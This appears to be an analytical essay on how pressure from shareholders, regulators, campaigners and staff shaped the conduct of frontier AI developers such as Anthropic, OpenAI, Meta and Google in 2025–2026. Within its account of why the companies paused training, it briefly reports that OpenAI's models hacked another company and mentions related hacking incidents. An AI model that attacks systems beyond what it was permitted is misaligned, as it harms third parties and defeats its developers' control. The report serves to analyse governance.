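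Anthropic delayed the next model because it judged that its safeguards weren't yet good enough, much as its 2023 policy had promised. It had given up that promise nine months earlier. A company can evidently accept some restraint without committing to it in advance, but outsiders then can't predict when it will or how much.

### Was six weeks a lot?

Amodei called the delay very substantial, because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. But in a model built by forecasters at the AI Futures Project, a research group that studies how quickly AI might advance, the delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, which the forecasters think is slightly too low (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*).

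The estimated loss is only three days, about 7 percent of the six-week delay, because Anthropic delayed one training run but did not stop its research. Its staff can presumably keep improving their methods during the six weeks, and the run that starts in January will benefit. The estimate comes from a model of how AI research speeds itself up, which nobody can yet check against experience, but the basic point doesn't depend on the exact figure.

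Amodei and the forecasters are also measuring different things. A company might lose a good deal of money by releasing a model six weeks late even if the world reaches dangerous AI at almost the same time. Lost sales matter for judging whether Anthropic accepted a real sacrifice, but any gain in public safety depends instead on whether Anthropic used the time to improve its security and alignment.

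The delay is also short relative to the company's pace. A few weeks earlier, METR had estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do well-specified tasks about twice as fast as the year before (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). Even if all progress stopped for six weeks, a company working at double speed would achieve as much in the other 46 weeks of the year as it previously would have in 92.

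Anthropic's other new measure may do more. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, the company won't use that model for research on making future models more capable. Lifland estimates that keeping this up as AI took over more of the research would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks, and the automation of nearly all office work by about four. But Anthropic has adopted the measure only as an experiment. Amodei himself suggests that a law should require 60 to 90 days, so 14 days may be as long as Anthropic thinks it can wait while its rivals don't wait at all.

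Some critics consider this far too little. Olle Häggström had compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometers an hour through fog near the Grand Canyon, and Amodei's earlier proposals to slowing to 50. After reading about the 14 days, he wrote in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026) that he should have said 85 kilometers an hour rather than 50.

It is also difficult to confirm that the delay changed Anthropic's plans. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post, one reader wondered whether the company had just finished pretraining one set of models and needed its computers for the next stage of their training anyway. Another replied that a fake pause would be so outrageous that someone inside would expose it, which is somewhat reassuring. Anthropic has also begun giving outside evaluators access similar to its employees', and they would be well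 placed to settle the question if Anthropic let them publish the answer.

### Asking for limits on everyone

OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Sam Altman and Greg Brockman, on the same day as Amodei's essay. The proposal called for limits on how capable AI may become relative to people. Developers would agree on a series of thresholds, and a company would have to show that it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. The limits could loosen as safety methods improved.

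Constantin (2026) explains in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI wants developers to share the same rules so that cautious ones don't fall behind. If everyone followed them, a developer could pause without losing business to its rivals, as in the earlier example of a joint pause. So far the proposal is only a statement. OpenAI suggests measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, but the proposal doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

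An agreement among competitors to slow down will be hard to reach. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reported that Altman had taken his staff through three proposals the industry had discussed, and predicted that OpenAI would find it difficult to get all the frontier developers to accept one. Such an agreement may also break laws against collusion. Amodei's September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), noted that some useful forms of coordination are legally challenging and would need government support. The essay proposed three steps, but Anthropic committed to taking only the first on its own, which was to let in outside evaluators. The other two, the ones that would limit the pace of progress, required other companies or countries to take part.

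A limit among American companies wouldn't remove foreign competition. Amodei puts Chinese models 6 to 12 months behind, which leaves a little room to slow down. Lifland thinks making advanced AI safe will take many years, so the United States would need an agreement with China. Amodei seems to expect a much shorter slowdown to be enough, and this difference explains much of their disagreement about what Anthropic should do on its own.

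### Did outside pressure cause any of it?

Outside pressure probably contributed to the pauses of 2026, but new evidence of danger explains their timing better. In March 2023, campaigners asked for a six-month pause, and no major developer agreed. More than three years later, OpenAI stopped training within weeks of an alarming incident and then stopped again. Amodei wrote that a pause had made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak for researchers to learn much from the extra time. The two reasons he gave for changing his mind, the Hugging Face incident and the speed at which AI was now helping to build better AI, were not moral appeals.

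In the summer of 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic faced many of the same campaigners, journalists and lawmakers, yet in August OpenAI had paused some training and Anthropic hadn't. The obvious difference is that the worst incident had happened at OpenAI. The comparison is crude, because the incident also brought more criticism on OpenAI, and Anthropic had reported less serious incidents of its own.

The case that Anthropic acted under pressure is stronger for November, when it acted without a new incident. Ortutay notes that pressure on the industry had been growing for months. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that power in Washington was about to change hands and that calls for restrictions on AI were building. Some of the companies' staff doubted that their employers' strongest unreleased models were safe. Any of these might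 have influenced Anthropic, and a chief executive has good reason to describe a decision as voluntary.

Amodei also used the essay to propose a federal law, and presented Anthropic's voluntary measures as showing that the company believed in the law's principles. This resembles DuPont's early promise to stop making CFCs. A six-week delay could be worthwhile if it helped persuade lawmakers that slower development is practical, especially if the resulting law also bound Anthropic's rivals. This motive is compatible with sincere concern about safety, and nothing Anthropic has published makes it possible to separate the two.

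Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 15.9 percent on the day of the announcement. One day's price change is weak evidence of what investors thought of the delay, but it gives no sign that they expected the delay to cost the company much.

Anthropic has promised to extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on safety by January. An extension would be a harder test than the first six weeks, because the company would have to admit its safeguards were still inadequate and its rivals would have more time to catch up.

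## Does it matter who owns and controls the company?

Who owns a technology company determines whom campaigners must persuade, but it does not reliably predict whether persuasion will work. At Meta, Alphabet and xAI, one or two founders can outvote everyone else, yet those companies have responded quite differently to appeals about AI safety. Control made the clearest difference at OpenAI, which in May 2025 dropped a plan to end its nonprofit parent's control of its business. A public campaign had opposed the plan, but two state attorneys general could also have challenged it in court.

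### Should shareholders vote or sell?

Friedman's advice that shareholders spend their own money on good causes works only if they can undo a harm as cheaply as the company can avoid it, as Oliver Hart and Luigi Zingales (2017) argued in *Companies Should Maximize Shareholder Welfare Not Market Value*. In one of their examples, Walmart shareholders worried about mass shootings could donate their share of the profit from high-capacity gun magazines to a gun control campaign, but it would probably be much cheaper for Walmart to stop selling the magazines. Hart and Zingales therefore want companies to let shareholders vote on such questions, and to follow the result even if it lowers the share price.

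They also describe a problem they call amoral drift. Suppose most shareholders in a clean company would vote against polluting. A bidder who plans to pollute offers slightly more than the current share price. Each small shareholder can reason that her few shares won't decide whether the takeover succeeds, so she sells. If the others reason the same way, the company ends up polluting even though most of its former owners opposed it.

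Eleonora Broccardo, Hart and Zingales (2022) compared voting with selling and boycotting in *Exit versus Voice*. In a simplified version of their model, cleaning up costs a company c and spares other people a harm of h. A shareholder owns a fraction s of the company and values a dollar in someone else's pocket at λ dollars. If her vote decides the matter, she votes to clean up when

λ[h − (1 − s)c] > sc

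The right side is her own loss. The left side is the net benefit to others (the benefit to everyone else minus the cost to the other shareholders), multiplied by how much she cares about them.

Small shareholders need very little concern for strangers to vote for restraint, because each of them loses so little money by it. Suppose a company can spend $100 million on a cleanup that prevents $300 million of harm. Someone who owns a millionth of the company loses $100, so she votes yes if she values a stranger's dollar at more than a twenty-thousandth of a cent. A founder with 13 percent, roughly Mark Zuckerberg's stake in Meta, loses $13 million and votes yes only if he values a stranger's dollar at more than about six cents.

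Selling is much less effective in the model. The shares go to a buyer who cares less, and the company cleans up only if so many people sell that the lower share price hurts it more than cleaning up would. Broccardo and her coauthors conclude that voting achieves the socially desirable result if most investors are even slightly responsible, whereas selling and boycotts do so only if everybody is significantly responsible. Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen similarly estimated in *The Impact of Impact Investing* that divestment affects companies' cost of capital too little to change what they invest in.

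The argument for voting might be stronger still for AI, because many investors own shares in several developers. If one developer pauses and its customers move to another, such an investor recovers part of her loss. But she also has to believe that the harm, h, is large, and experts disagree far more about the size of the danger from AI than about the harm from a factory. The model also assumes that shareholders' votes decide what the company does.

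### What responsible owners have achieved

Shareholders can sometimes win against a company's management. In 2021 Engine No. 1, a small hedge fund that owned about 0.02 percent of ExxonMobil, persuaded large investors to elect three of its candidates to the oil company's board because of concerns about climate change. It is less clear that the new directors changed much. Two years later Exxon agreed to buy a large shale oil producer for about $60 billion.

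If shareholders' consciences made a large difference, we might expect companies with many public shareholders to behave differently from privately owned ones. Sophie Shive and Margaret Forster (2020) compared the two in *Corporate Governance and Pollution Externalities of Public and Private Firms*, using American data on greenhouse gas emissions from 2007 to 2016. After controlling for industry, location and other characteristics, they found that independent private companies were less likely than public ones to pollute and to incur environmental penalties. Private companies backed by investment firms did no better than public ones.

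So being private doesn't seem to be what matters. This may be because a family that owns its company can choose to give up profit, like Friedman's sole proprietor, while an investment firm has promised its own investors a return. Public companies with more mutual fund ownership had lower emissions, which suggests that shareholder oversight may help too. But these are correlations. A company may go public because it needs a lot of capital for polluting equipment, and mutual funds may prefer cleaner companies.

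Davidson Heath and colleagues (2023) tested that last possibility in *Does Socially Responsible Investing Change Firm Behavior?* They found that socially responsible funds chose companies with less pollution, safer workplaces and more satisfied employees. To see whether the funds also improved these companies, they used an outside shock that changed how much money the funds had to invest. The companies' conduct didn't change significantly. This suggests that choosing which shares to hold does little to change companies, but it is weaker evidence about what determined voting could do, because the funds made little use of shareholder proposals.

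### Who can say yes at the AI developers?

The investors in most frontier developers couldn't force a change even if they all wanted one. Dual-class shares give founders more voting power than their economic stake alone would, and buyers have become used to them. Of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025, 15 had more than one class of share, according to figures from the finance professor Jay Ritter cited in *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026).

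| Company | Whom a campaigner has to persuade | Who could overrule them |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | No other shareholder |
| Alphabet (Google) | Larry Page and Sergey Brin, or the managers they support | Other shareholders, if the two disagree |
| xAI | Elon Musk | No other shareholder |
| OpenAI | The directors of the OpenAI Foundation | State attorneys general, on some matters |
| Anthropic | Its seven founders, and the trustees who choose most directors | Possibly founders and employees together, against the trust |

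At Meta and Alphabet, the founders hold shares that carry ten votes each. Zuckerberg had about 61 percent of Meta's votes in 2024, and Page and Brin together had just over half of Alphabet's. Zuckerberg also runs Meta, so he is the obvious person to approach. It is less clear whom to approach at Alphabet, because neither founder manages it day to day. Persuading the head of DeepMind, its AI laboratory, isn't enough. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2021 that Google had refused DeepMind's long-standing request for a more independent legal structure.

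Musk controls xAI through the rocket company SpaceX, which Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) names as xAI's owner. While SpaceX was private, he held more than three-quarters of its votes. xAI began as a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must weigh a stated public purpose alongside shareholders' interests. By May 2024 it had dropped that status, but journalists didn't report the change until more than a year later, so outsiders had no chance to object.

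The OpenAI Foundation, a nonprofit, appoints the directors of OpenAI's business, a public benefit corporation. When the current structure took effect in October 2025, the foundation owned about 26 percent of the business and Microsoft about 27 percent. The foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model. But nearly all the foundation's directors also sat on the board of the business, so mostly the same people ran the company and had the power to overrule it.

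### Anthropic's founders and trustees

Anthropic has the most complicated structure. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust is a group of up to five people with no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023), written by the lawyers who drafted the arrangement, explains that the trust would gradually gain the power to elect most of the board. It now elects four of the seven directors.

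Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed in October before the company sold shares to the public, added a special share for its seven founders. That share has 50.1 percent of the votes on general matters, including the election of the other three directors. Lichtenberg reports that each founder owned about 240 million ordinary shares, so the seven together owned roughly a tenth of the company. Amazon and Google together own more than a quarter, but Zinner explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* (2026) that their shares carry no general vote. The two companies have contracts that govern when Anthropic can draw on financing or computing capacity, but there is no evidence that either has used them to influence Anthropic's conduct.

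A campaigner therefore has two small groups to approach. Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* that the trustees choose most of the directors but have no authority over strategy or daily management. When Anthropic filed to go public, the four sitting trustees were a global health executive, a national security expert, a physicist and a former chairman of the Federal Reserve. Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that they look like a good body for corporate governance but not for AI safety.

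The founders vote their special share as a group. If no majority of them agrees, its votes are split in the same way as those of the ordinary shares, so a campaigner who divided the founders would let the other shareholders decide. Otherwise those shareholders can't outvote the founders, and Anthropic warned in the filing that they "generally will not be able to affect the outcome of any matter".

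It is less clear who can overrule the trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* had complained that stockholders could apparently change or abolish it under terms that Anthropic hadn't published. Fortune (2026) reported in June that a supermajority of investors could terminate it. In *Anthropic's corporate structure*, the pseudonymous blogger loops (2026) found no such provision in the company's charter that October and inferred that it must be in the trust agreement, which isn't public. Mowshowitz reads the share filing as letting the founders overrule the trust with the agreement of the employees, who have their own class of shares with limited votes. If the people the trust oversees can dismiss it, it may still be useful because dismissing it would be embarrassing, but the trust is then itself a form of moral suasion.

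Public benefit status adds less outside control than it might seem to. Anthropic's directors have to balance shareholders' financial interests against the company's mission and the interests of people its conduct affects. Under Delaware law, however, only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, so someone harmed by a model cannot. If the company is listed, those suing must own at least $2 million of its stock, or 2 percent of the shares if that is less.

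The protections against investors also guard against amoral drift. A bidder can't take over Anthropic and abandon its mission just by buying ordinary shares. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026) describes another barrier. Once most of the founders have left, the board will split into three groups with staggered three-year terms. Staggered terms slow a hostile takeover, but they also make directors less responsive to shareholders who want more caution.

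### The votes at Meta and Alphabet

At their 2024 annual meetings, shareholders of Meta and Alphabet voted on whether the companies should report each year on the risks of false information produced by generative AI. Arjuna Capital, an investment firm that campaigns on social issues, led the effort. The proposal received roughly one-sixth of the votes at each company.

That heavy defeat doesn't show how other shareholders voted, because the founders held most of the votes. If Zuckerberg voted all his shares against the proposal, other shareholders cast at most 39 percent of the votes, and more than 40 percent of those votes supported it. The same calculation for Alphabet puts support among other shareholders at a third or more. A proposal that year for Apple to report on its use of AI won 37.5 percent. Apple has no controlling founder, so its result directly shows what its investors thought.

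The proposal at Meta would have failed even if every outside shareholder had voted for it. Passing it wouldn't have bound the company either, because proposals of this kind are advisory in the United States. And it asked only for a report, the second step on the scale of change used earlier. We can tell from these votes that many investors want more disclosure about AI, but not whether they would support giving up a profitable model.

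Zuckerberg's voting control let him ignore the shareholder votes and wait out the advertisers' boycott in 2020. But a controlling founder can also ignore investors who want him to move faster. Someone with 61 percent of the votes could pause a model without fearing for his job, which few chief executives can do. Founder control therefore makes it easier both to refuse moral appeals and to accept costly restraint, and the outcome depends heavily on one person's views.

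### How OpenAI's nonprofit kept control

OpenAI began as a nonprofit in 2015. In 2019 it set up a for-profit arm that could raise money from investors, with a limit on their returns, while the nonprofit kept control. In December 2024 OpenAI proposed to turn that arm into a public benefit corporation in which the nonprofit would own shares but no longer have control.

Many people objected. Early in 2025 a coalition of California charities and civic groups asked the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, to protect OpenAI's charitable assets. In April, 12 former employees offered a brief supporting Musk's lawsuit against the conversion. Later that month former staff, law professors and AI researchers published *Not For Private Gain*, an open letter that asked Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathy Jennings, to stop the conversion. The signatories included Hart and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer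 of modern AI.

Less than two weeks later, on May 5, OpenAI announced that the nonprofit would keep control. It said it decided this "after hearing from civic leaders" and after discussions with both attorneys general.

The attorneys general probably mattered more. OpenAI is headquartered in California and incorporated in Delaware, and both states' attorneys general can sue to stop the misuse of a charity's assets. Jennings, Delaware's attorney general, had said publicly in December that she was reviewing the plan, nearly four months before the open letter. OpenAI was also in a hurry because its investors, led by SoftBank, could withhold billions of dollars if it didn't finish restructuring by the end of 2025. A long court case would have been expensive even if OpenAI had eventually won.

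What the campaigners failed to win supports the same conclusion. The May plan removed the limit on investors' returns, which critics had valued as a way to keep extreme profits for the public. The civic coalition also wanted OpenAI's charitable assets moved to a genuinely independent charity, and that didn't happen either. OpenAI gave way on control, where its legal position was most exposed, but not on these two points. That would be hard to explain if public embarrassment had been the main force.

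The campaign may still have influenced the officials. An attorney general has many charities to supervise and is less likely to risk a fight with a famous company if nobody else seems to care. Former employees could explain what the nonprofit's control had meant in practice, and law professors could supply arguments. Most of the campaigners evidently understood that the attorneys general held the power, since they wrote to them instead of to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Musk also offered $97.4 billion for the nonprofit's assets in February 2025, which made it harder for OpenAI to argue that control was worth little. Outsiders cannot tell how much each of these contributed.

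In October 2025 both attorneys general let OpenAI go ahead with a revised restructuring. Under the terms they negotiated, directors of the business must consider only the mission, not shareholders' returns, when deciding questions of safety and security. These terms may not be permanent. Fortune quoted one observer who would not be surprised if OpenAI asked to modify them should they interfere with selling shares to the public.

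### "Not a safe AI company"

No comparable official backed the campaign against Anthropic. On November 18, 2026, the day before the company's shares began trading, the nonprofit Center for AI Safety published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories accuse Anthropic of racing to be the first to build self-improving AI while warning that it could escape human control, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

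According to *‘Not a safe AI company’* (Constantin, 2026), the organizers' announcement accused Anthropic of presenting self-improving AI to investors as an advantage, abandoning in February its promise to pause, and lobbying to weaken safety bills. About 430 people had signed by the next evening, according to *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart* (Frank, 2026). They included the psychologist Steven Pinker, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, and Guillaume Verdon, who wants AI developed as fast as possible. Hart signed this one too. A few signatories work for other AI companies, but most have no obvious commercial reason to attack Anthropic.

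Anthropic had already made its main defense, arguing since 2023 that powerful AI is coming regardless, so it is better to have developers who care about safety at the frontier than to leave it to others. It gave similar reasons for dropping its promise to pause. The signatories are therefore right that Anthropic is racing, and the dispute is over whether the race would be more dangerous without it. On lobbying, Anthropic could point out that it publicly supported California's 2025 law on frontier developers before the legislature passed it. The charge that it "quietly" weakened its pledges fits many of the smaller changes that Zhu found, but not its decision to drop the promise to pause.

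The statement had no visible effect on the share sale. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion, the most ever in an initial public offering, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Stan (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price* that the shares closed 17 percent above their $83 offer price on the first day, although the wider market was falling. They lost about half of that gain the next day. American companies' shares have risen by almost a fifth on average on their first day of trading since 1980, so Anthropic's first-day gain was ordinary. Some investors may have stayed away because of the statement, but others were willing to buy in their place, much as the theory of selling predicts.

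The timing made sense in one respect, because a company needs investors more before it sells shares than afterward. Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the public offering and a concurrent private sale. Zinner puts its contractual commitments for the following year at about $70.7 billion. It could now pay those for some time without raising more money.

Eadicicco (2026) reported in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* that Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models twelve days after the statement so that its safety measures could catch up. Anthropic announced its training delay the same day. Both steps went further than Mowshowitz had expected from the October filing. He took the filing to mean that Anthropic would accept outside evaluators on its own but wouldn't slow down unless the whole industry did.

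The statement and the share sale happened at almost exactly the same time, so it's hard to tell from the timing which one influenced what followed. Before the sale, a pause might have frightened buyers, and afterward Anthropic had their money and its founders had secure control. Concern inside the company was also growing. The safest conclusion is that the statement didn't prevent Anthropic from slowing down and may have made it slightly more eager to.

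The statement also made no request that Anthropic could grant. It called on people to "reject" the company's attempt to gain power, without naming a policy to restore or a model to withhold. Such a broad coalition probably required this omission, since Verdon and the safety researchers could agree that Anthropic was misleading people but not on what it should do instead. By contrast, the advertisers who boycotted Facebook had ten demands that could be checked. The statement may do more damage to Anthropic's standing with people who used to defend it. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) describes an acrimonious split between the company and the safety movement that helped create it.

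### How well does ownership predict the response?

Ownership predicts a company's response rather poorly. Founders control the votes behind Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, yet the three companies' latest grades from the Future of Life Institute range from C to F. Ownership also can't explain why one company changes over time. Zuckerberg controlled Facebook both when it banned Holocaust denial in 2020 and when it relaxed its rules on hateful speech in 2025. The political pressure had changed by then, and perhaps his opinions had too.

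Five companies are too few to show whether a formal public mission improves conduct, particularly when they also differ in wealth, customers and how advanced their models are. Anthropic and OpenAI, the two public benefit corporations among the five, had the best grades. But their founders chose that form because they were already worried about AI, so it may reflect their concern rather than cause good conduct. xAI also chose the form and then gave it up.

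Formal control can also fail when someone tries to use it. OpenAI's nonprofit board had undisputed authority to dismiss Altman, and did so in November 2023. Most of the staff then threatened to leave, and he was back within five days of his dismissal.

Ownership helps predict which kind of pressure could work. Shareholders can embarrass Zuckerberg with a vote but can't defeat him, so campaigners at Meta might do better to press him directly or through regulators. Campaigners at OpenAI could appeal to officials with authority over a charity, which wasn't possible at xAI. At Anthropic, four founders who agree can decide most shareholder votes. That will change as founders leave, because their special share disappears once their group has had fewer than three members for 90 days. Ordinary shareholders will then be able to decide those votes for the first time, which may show whether they want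 more or less restraint than the founders did.

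## When does pressure from staff and fellow researchers work?

Pressure from staff works best when many of them want the same thing and the company would give up little by agreeing. Google's staff got the company out of a small military contract in 2018, and OpenAI dropped its harsh terms for departing employees within a week of the terms becoming public in 2024. In the most forceful staff revolt at any AI developer, OpenAI's employees demanded the return of a dismissed chief executive in November 2023, not more caution. In 2026 many researchers at the leading developers warned openly that their work might end in catastrophe, but they addressed their main joint request to the US government. As far as outsiders know, no developer's staff have threatened to leave in large numbers unless it paused a model.

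### What researchers can threaten, and what holds them back

Losing a senior researcher hurts an AI developer more than losing a customer who pays perhaps $20 a month for a chatbot. The researcher takes away years of knowledge about training models, often to a rival, and colleagues may follow. Few people have this knowledge, and companies compete hard to hire them. In 2025 Meta offered some researchers pay that journalists valued at $100 million or more.

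Staff can also refuse particular tasks. Bloomberg reported that in 2018 nine Google engineers declined to build a security feature the company needed to win more sensitive military work, and that Google postponed the feature.

Pay weakens the threat, because developers pay staff largely in shares. Suppose an engineer holds $10 million of her employer's shares, and a long pause would cut their value by 10 percent. Persuading the company to pause would cost her $1 million, while persuading it to drop a minor contract would cost her almost nothing. Leaving is also expensive for employees with unvested shares, which they don't own yet.

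Some companies also make departing staff sign non-disparagement terms, which forbid them to criticize the company. Layoffs weaken staff too, by reminding them that the company can manage without them. Google cut 12,000 jobs in 2023, and in 2024 it dismissed about 50 people after sit-ins against a cloud contract with the Israeli government.

Belief in the company's mission attracts people who care about safety, but it also gives them a reason to stay when they are unhappy, since they may think a less careful company would otherwise take the lead. If they leave, the company may become less cautious, because their replacements may worry less about safety. Responsible investors have the same problem when they sell their shares to people who don't mind what the company does.

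### Google and the Pentagon

In 2017 Google began work on Project Maven, a US Defense Department program that used AI to identify people and vehicles in drone footage. Many Google employees learned of this in early 2018. About 4,000 employees, less than 5 percent of the workforce, eventually signed a letter to the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, which began "We believe that Google should not be in the business of war". They asked him to cancel the contract and to promise that Google would never build technology for warfare. About a dozen employees resigned, and more than 1,000 academics supported the protest in their own open letter.

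On June 1, 2018, Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract when it expired the following March. A week later it published AI principles, promising not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated international norms. This was less than the staff had asked for, since Google finished the contract and kept working for the military in other areas, but it did change what the company would sell.

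Executives told staff the contract was worth $9 million, less than a ten-thousandth of Google's annual revenue. But journalists obtained internal emails that mentioned hopes it would grow to $250 million a year, so Google may have given up more than that. In October 2018 Google also withdrew from bidding for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, partly because it couldn't be sure the work would fit its new principles. It admitted it lacked some of the government certifications the contract required, so it might not have won anyway.

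Staff at Amazon and Microsoft made similar demands and failed. In June 2018 Amazon workers wrote to Jeff Bezos asking him to stop selling facial recognition to the police, but Amazon carried on for another two years. In February 2019 Microsoft workers wrote a letter objecting to a $479 million contract to supply the US Army with headsets. The chief executive, Satya Nadella, replied that Microsoft would not withhold technology from the institutions of elected governments. Each letter attracted hundreds of signatures, compared with thousands at Google, and Microsoft's contract was worth about 50 times Maven's initial value. Either difference could explain why only Google gave way.

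In February 2025, Google removed its weapons pledge from its principles, less than seven years after making it. Demis Hassabis, then head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior executive, justified the change by arguing that democracies should lead in developing AI and that companies should work with governments to support national security. Some staff objected, but Google didn't reverse the decision. In 2024, nearly 200 people at DeepMind had asked the company to end its military contracts, with no visible result.

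By then Google had much more to lose by refusing military work. In 2022 it had won a share of a Pentagon cloud program worth up to $9 billion, and by the end of 2024 OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had opened their models to American defense agencies. Google's staff had also been through two years of layoffs. Keeping limits on military use can also hurt a company, as Anthropic found in its 2026 dispute with the Pentagon. Other contractors, including Palantir, continued the work on Maven, so the Pentagon never had to do without it.

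### OpenAI's staff bring back Sam Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on November 17, 2023, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft unless the directors reinstated him and resigned. Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist, who had voted as a director to dismiss Altman, also signed. The board gave in and reinstated Altman.

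The threat was highly credible because about nine-tenths of the staff had signed and Microsoft had promised jobs to all of them. Employees also had money at stake, since the dismissal endangered a planned sale of their shares to investors at a price that valued OpenAI at $86 billion. Loyalty to Altman and the board's failure to explain itself also mattered.

The revolt removed directors who were unusually worried about AI, and any future board that wants to restrain a popular chief executive will remember it. But it was not simply a vote against safety, because the directors never publicly gave safety as their reason for dismissing the chief executive, and a review by the law firm WilmerHale later concluded that concerns about product safety had not led to the dismissal. Staff can use their power for any goal, and in 2023 most of OpenAI's staff wanted the company to continue much as before.

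### Exit terms and computing power

Six months later, a much smaller group of former employees won a quick victory over OpenAI. In May 2024 Vox reported that people leaving the company had to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement or risk losing shares they had already earned. The agreement also forbade them to mention that it existed. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who forecast AI's effects, had refused to sign, although he estimated the shares made up about 85 percent of his family's wealth.

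Altman replied that he was embarrassed and hadn't known about the threat to people's shares. Vox then published company documents with his signature that contained such provisions. Less than a week after the first report, OpenAI told former employees that it would not take their vested shares and released most of them from the agreement.

OpenAI gave up little by making the concession, since it said it had never taken anyone's shares. The terms were also hard to defend in public, particularly for a company that needed to keep recruiting. Yet the change made later pressure easier. The following month, 13 current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter asking for protection when they warned the public about risks. Twelve former OpenAI employees later opposed the company's restructuring in court.

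Researchers had much less success that month with a more expensive request. In 2023 OpenAI had promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured to a team studying how to control AI systems smarter than people. Jan Leike, who led the team with Sutskever, resigned in May 2024 and complained that the team had struggled to get computing power. Sources told Fortune that the team never received anything close to the promised amount. OpenAI dissolved the team and moved the remaining members to other groups. Both disputes were very public and involved the same management, but granting this request would have left less computing power for new products.

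### Asking Washington instead of the boss

On July 28, 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its models had hacked another company, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a joint appeal. The signatories came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and other companies (Stan, 2026, *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*). More than 1,300 people had signed by early September.

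The signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) ask only that the US government support international work on technical and political ways to control the pace of automated AI development. They warn that AI may soon do most AI research, and that progress could then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. They add that each company and country is under intense pressure not to slow down alone.

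The employees did not ask their employers to do anything, or ask anyone to slow down yet, which made their letter easy for executives to support. Dario Amodei signed it, as did the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. ABC7 Los Angeles' *Employees at the world’s biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026) reported the companies' replies. OpenAI agreed that development might need pacing, Anthropic was "glad to see broad agreement", Meta declined to comment, and Google had not responded by publication.

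A letter that the chief executive signs is weak evidence of whether staff can influence him. The letter may still have been useful. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at the developer Thinking Machines, wrote in a comment on his own signature that the letter helped establish common knowledge that companies might need to coordinate. A researcher who privately favors a slowdown is more likely to argue for it after learning that the chief scientist does too. Schulman also wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved, which went further than the letter.

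The immediate effect on the companies' plans was small. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'*, suggests that growing concern among researchers partly explains why OpenAI and Anthropic paused some work that summer. The hacking incidents explain the pauses at least as well, since both companies were investigating them at the time. On August 28, a month after the letter, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than any it had released.

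### One resignation and a promise to let evaluators in

On September 8, 2026, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and published a series of posts accusing it and OpenAI, a former employer, of "gambling with our lives". Researchers had resigned with similar warnings before, but this time senior colleagues who were staying publicly agreed with much of what he wrote. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science, put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 percent. Samuel Marks, another team leader, wrote that more senior employees tended to be more worried.

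Huamani reported in *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) that the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. The blogger paddo argues in *I Agree With Jacob* (2026) that they spread so far because insiders confirmed them. That is plausible, though Coxon had also arranged for *The Wall Street Journal* to publish an interview 18 minutes before his first post.

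Coxon told Mills (2026), in *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company*, that he had left two months before any of his Anthropic shares would vest, so he had nothing to gain by exaggerating how powerful its models were. This made him a more credible critic, but he was still a limited one because he had been there only four months, still owned shares in OpenAI, and had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat its competitors. He was worried that the race would force it to.

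Four days after the resignation, Amodei published the essay that promised to let in outside evaluators to check whether Anthropic followed its own safety practices and to report incidents. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) describes evaluators with offices, badges and company laptops, and reports that Altman promised OpenAI would do the same.

This is a change of procedure, the third step on the four-step scale, and it could make later promises easier to check. But Coxon had suggested that the situation might require a temporary ban on making models more capable, while Amodei wrote that pacing did not mean halting training. paddo therefore concluded that Amodei's professed agreement with Coxon "cost nothing and changed nothing". That seems unfair to the evaluators, who may well find things that embarrass Anthropic, but paddo is right that nothing changed on the ban.

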